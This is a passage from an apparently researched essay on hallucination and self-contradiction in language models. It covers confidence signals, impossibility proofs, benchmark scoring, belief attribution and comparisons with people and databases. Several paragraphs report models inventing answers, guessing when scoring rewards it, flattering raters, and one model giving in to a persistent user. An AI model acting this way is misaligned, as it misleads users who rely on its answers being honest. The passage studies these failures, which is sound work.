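Rosenbacke and colleagues make the narrower claim that nothing in a model registers whether it is recalling, inferring or guessing. They propose an "Epistemic Control Loop" that would monitor generation for signs of instability and adjust the choice of tokens. They acknowledge that the signals it would use are still hypotheses, and they describe the loop as an added layer, not a new architecture. If they are right, the problem is a missing part that developers could add rather than a limit on statistical generation.

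Some models can detect, though imperfectly, whether they have the information to answer a question. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes Anthropic research that found a circuit that produces "I don't know" by default. A signal for familiar names switches the circuit off. This can happen even when the model lacks the answer, and the model then invents one. The finding is evidence against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models have no internal monitor of uncertainty.

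Such signals are more useful the better they separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish this ability from calibration, which requires only that stated confidence match the average rate of success. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. In the studies they reviewed, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was usually 70 to 85 per cent.

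Yona and colleagues simulated a model that answered 75 of every 100 questions correctly, with a confidence signal that ranked answers correctly 71 per cent of the time. Cutting the error rate to 5 per cent meant withholding 52 per cent of the right answers, or 39 of the 75. With a signal that ranked answers correctly 85 per cent of the time, it still meant withholding about 28 per cent of them. They conjecture that models may never separate truth from error perfectly, and recommend that models express their uncertainty instead. In their scheme, "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Such statements would warn readers of unstable answers, but not of errors that a model repeats every time.

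### What the impossibility proofs establish

The broadest proof that error is inevitable comes from a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) restates it in a stronger form. The proof uses a diagonal argument, which can run as follows. We can list every possible question and every possible language model, since each model is a computer program. We then choose the right answers so that the answer to question *k* differs from the output of each of the first *k* models. The fifth model, for example, is wrong on the fifth question and every later one, and every other model on the list also fails on infinitely many questions.

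This proves that for some set of right answers, every program makes errors. However, those answers are constructed specifically to make the programs fail, and a program can fail on infinitely many questions while still failing extremely rarely. For example, if the first question on the list comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, all the questions from the 21st onwards together come up about once in a million times.

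Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training procedure, given enough correct examples, can push the chance of a hallucination below any level above zero. The result holds for any set of right answers and any fixed distribution of questions. It is compatible with the diagonal proof because more training data produces a different model, further down that proof's list, whose failures can begin later.

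The procedure in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorises questions with their answers and returns a blank for anything else. It needs examples of nearly every question short enough to be likely. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, so nobody could build such a model. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the data requirement can be huge. They aim to prove that when hallucinations cause practical trouble, the explanation must lie in the data or the algorithm, not in the diagonal argument.

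*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) replies that this result requires a closed environment, in which the test questions are fully consistent with the training data. In an open world, a model has to generalise to new cases, and even a reasonable generalisation can be wrong. The objection is sound, but it attributes error to limited evidence rather than to computation, and people also have to reason from limited evidence.

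Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that says more about actual training. It applies to base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. Use the model as a test that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and apply the test to an even mix of valid statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors. If the test is wrong at a rate of $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$, the model's own rate of error when it writes is

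$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

An error that the test wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so such errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of all errors. A valid statement that the test wrongly rejects has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so such statements make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output. If their share of the training text is larger, a calibrated model must produce errors to cover the difference. Here miscalibration (δ) is the gap between the share of accepted statements in the model's output and their share in the training text.

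For a birthday in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the test is wrong 10 per cent of the time and δ is 0.01, the model must err at least 18 per cent of the time. If δ is 0.2, the bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out an error rate of zero. For facts that follow no pattern, the bound is roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong.

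Pretraining pushes δ, the model's miscalibration, towards zero, because a miscalibrated model could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can raise δ again, as reinforcement learning did for GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. However, a miscalibrated model that escapes the bound won't necessarily make fewer errors, and can make more.

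*Innovation* (2026) reaches a similar limit by assuming that few statements outside the training data are true and that the data don't reveal which ones are. Under these assumptions, a model hallucinates at a rate proportional to how often it makes statements outside its data, and avoids hallucination entirely only if it never makes them. The assumptions suit birthdays much better than addition, because a model can work out sums it has never seen.

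These proofs all concern error, and a wrong answer can be stable. But the bound by Kalai and colleagues helps explain one kind of instability. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would give all 365 dates equal probability, so two sampled answers would agree only once in 365 attempts on average. With greedy decoding, the model would give the same date every time, and that date would probably be wrong. Training the model to answer "I don't know" would make it stable and honest.

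Computability theory sets a strict limit on the consistency of programs, statistical or not. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) uses a classical theorem that, for theories such as standard arithmetic, no program can always finish and answer "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they refute. If a program accepts the axioms and, for every statement, says "yes" to either the statement or its negation but not both, then the statements it accepts cannot all be consistent with one another. Otherwise, the program would do what the theorem rules out. The theorem concerns only inputs and outputs, so it applies to both neural and rule-based programs. A program can avoid the inconsistency by declining to answer some questions.

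### Length, next-token prediction and other causes

Even if some error is inevitable, it doesn't necessarily grow with length. The $(1-e)^n$ argument and Majumdar's theorems both assume that later text can't repair earlier errors. Without repair, the same arithmetic applies to a clerk copying a ledger by hand. A long output can be sound if a verifier rejects bad steps, as with the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

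The claim that next-token prediction causes instability can refer to how a model writes or how it learns. Kalai and colleagues point out that the chain rule holds for any distribution over texts, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. In their analysis, errors come from fitting the distribution of language, regardless of the order of writing. But they explicitly leave computation out of their analysis. Their argument therefore rules out token-by-token writing as a cause of ignorance about birthdays, but not as a cause of snowballing, where a model commits to "No" before doing the computation needed to answer. A direct test would train two models on the same text, one that writes from left to right and one that repeatedly revises its whole answer, and compare their errors.

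Limited memory is another possible cause. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) analyses how well a system with limited storage can tell facts from non-facts, whether or not the system works by next-token prediction. It relates the problem to filters, which are compact records used to test whether an item belongs to a set. A filter that accepts every stored item and wrongly accepts one in 100 others needs about 6.6 bits ($\log_2 100$) per stored item. With half that storage, it wrongly accepts about one in ten.

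Rewards matter as well. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing always beats "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and the same guess earns

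$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 9 = -6$$

points on average. This establishes that current scoring gives developers a reason to train models to guess, but not how many hallucinations it causes.

Models that all write token by token differ enormously in how often they guess. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, reports results from a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On questions they failed to answer correctly, models gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance at these rates:

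| Model | Wrong answer instead of "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent on an updated version of the test in November (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45 per cent of questions correctly. Such a wide spread between models means that generating text token by token does not determine how often a model guesses.

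Reliability on easy questions varies just as much. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find simple, arranged in families of four related prompts. The top five models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when four tries within a family all had to succeed. Four independent tries at 97 per cent would all succeed about 89 per cent of the time, so most of that drop comes from requiring four successes instead of one. Among 12 representative models, scores on the stricter measure ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent.

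### Belief and contradiction

Two statements can contradict each other even if nobody believes either, as two encyclopedia entries might. Whether a model has beliefs matters when judging whether it does anything wrong by contradicting itself. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that doesn't apply to something arational, such as a toaster.

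One argument is that the standard for a belief is truth, so a false belief is defective in a way that imagining something false is not. The purpose of a base model's internal states is to help predict the training text. That text is full of contradictions, so a base model that reproduces them is working as it should. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. If later training rewards truthful answers, a model's internal states can acquire truth as their purpose. They may then count as beliefs, and norms of coherence would apply to them.

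Hofweber and colleagues note as a weak point that human raters reward what they believe to be true. Research on sycophancy makes this more serious. If raters also reward agreement, the states may serve agreement as much as truth, and a model that tells two users opposite things could be doing what its training rewarded.

To apply norms about degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a number for how strongly a model believes a proposition *p*. They ask "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, $as(p)$, and of all the ways of dissenting, $ds(p)$, and define

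$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model assents to a claim with a probability of 0.5, dissents with 0.2 and avoids the question with 0.3, its credence in the claim is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Coherence then requires a credence of about 0.29 in the negation. This definition of credence assumes that the model answers sincerely. The result can also change with the rest of the context, so a model may have a different credence in every conversation.

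In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts that asked for a probability or a decision. The researchers inferred a single number, the supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

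Some prompts presented the same choice in different terms. For example, acting when the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet at 2 to 1. Weaker models often used different thresholds for these versions, while the strongest mostly did not.

The beliefs that Smolin and Wilder inferred still varied between runs. They had two models reason about a case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. Smolin and Wilder therefore find it useful to distinguish a model's beliefs from those of one instance, meaning the model together with a particular context.

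A model that is coherent in single decisions can also still give in under pressure. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder illustrate, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructed thresholds, but it often gave in to the persistent user in the experiments by Tang and colleagues.

The case for settled beliefs is stronger for agents that keep written notes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs under many philosophical accounts, because they store representations in English that guide their behaviour. A note such as "limit: 2,000 dollars" stays the same from one context to the next, unlike a probability that the model recomputes each time. Under some accounts, such agents would still not have beliefs because their internal make-up differs so much from a human's.

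### People, rules and databases

People contradict themselves too. Smolin and Wilder point out that humans show framing effects, act inconsistently with their stated beliefs and assign incoherent probabilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that people rarely notice whether they remember a conclusion, have inferred it or merely find it intuitive. People have safeguards, such as doubt and accountability to others, but these fail under time pressure.

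Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is biased, but argue that the world, other people and institutions keep correcting it. They compare people who have this support with a model that mostly works alone. A fairer comparison would give both the same aids or none. They reply that search and other tools make a model more convincing rather than more knowledgeable. That may be true of a model that only cites a document, but a failed software test or a rejected proof corrects a model much as it corrects a person.

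Direct measurements of instability in models and people are hard to compare. Researchers can ask a model the same question 1,000 times from an identical starting point, but a person remembers the previous answer and may repeat it just to be consistent. Many of the experiments on models have no human baseline. METR's data on long tasks include one, and human success also fell as tasks got longer, though more slowly than the models' success.

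Explicit rules and databases prevent some of these failures. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a calculator with a database of fixed questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It gives the same answer to a question every time, and if the entries are correct, it never hallucinates. But it can't answer most questions, including reworded versions of the stored ones, unless someone has added those wordings to the database.

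A spreadsheet would have added the costs of the eight friends' trip correctly, but if someone had typed 540 dollars for the train instead of 640, the total and the remaining budget would have been wrong too, which is also a cascading error. Correcting that cell would update everything that depends on it, whereas a model's recommendation of the boat tour stays in the context until the model revises it. Rules can also conflict, and in classical logic any statement follows from a single contradiction.

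Even a program that reasons perfectly from consistent axioms cannot settle every statement in a field as rich as arithmetic. It can search for a proof and a refutation of each statement at the same time and answer when it finds one. All its answers will follow from the axioms, but it will search forever on statements that the axioms leave undecided. Imamura notes that a program can, in principle, settle every question in some narrower theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

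Combining a language model with such a program brings back some of the instability. A database returns the same result for the same query, but the model has to write the query, and it may write different queries for two wordings of the same question.
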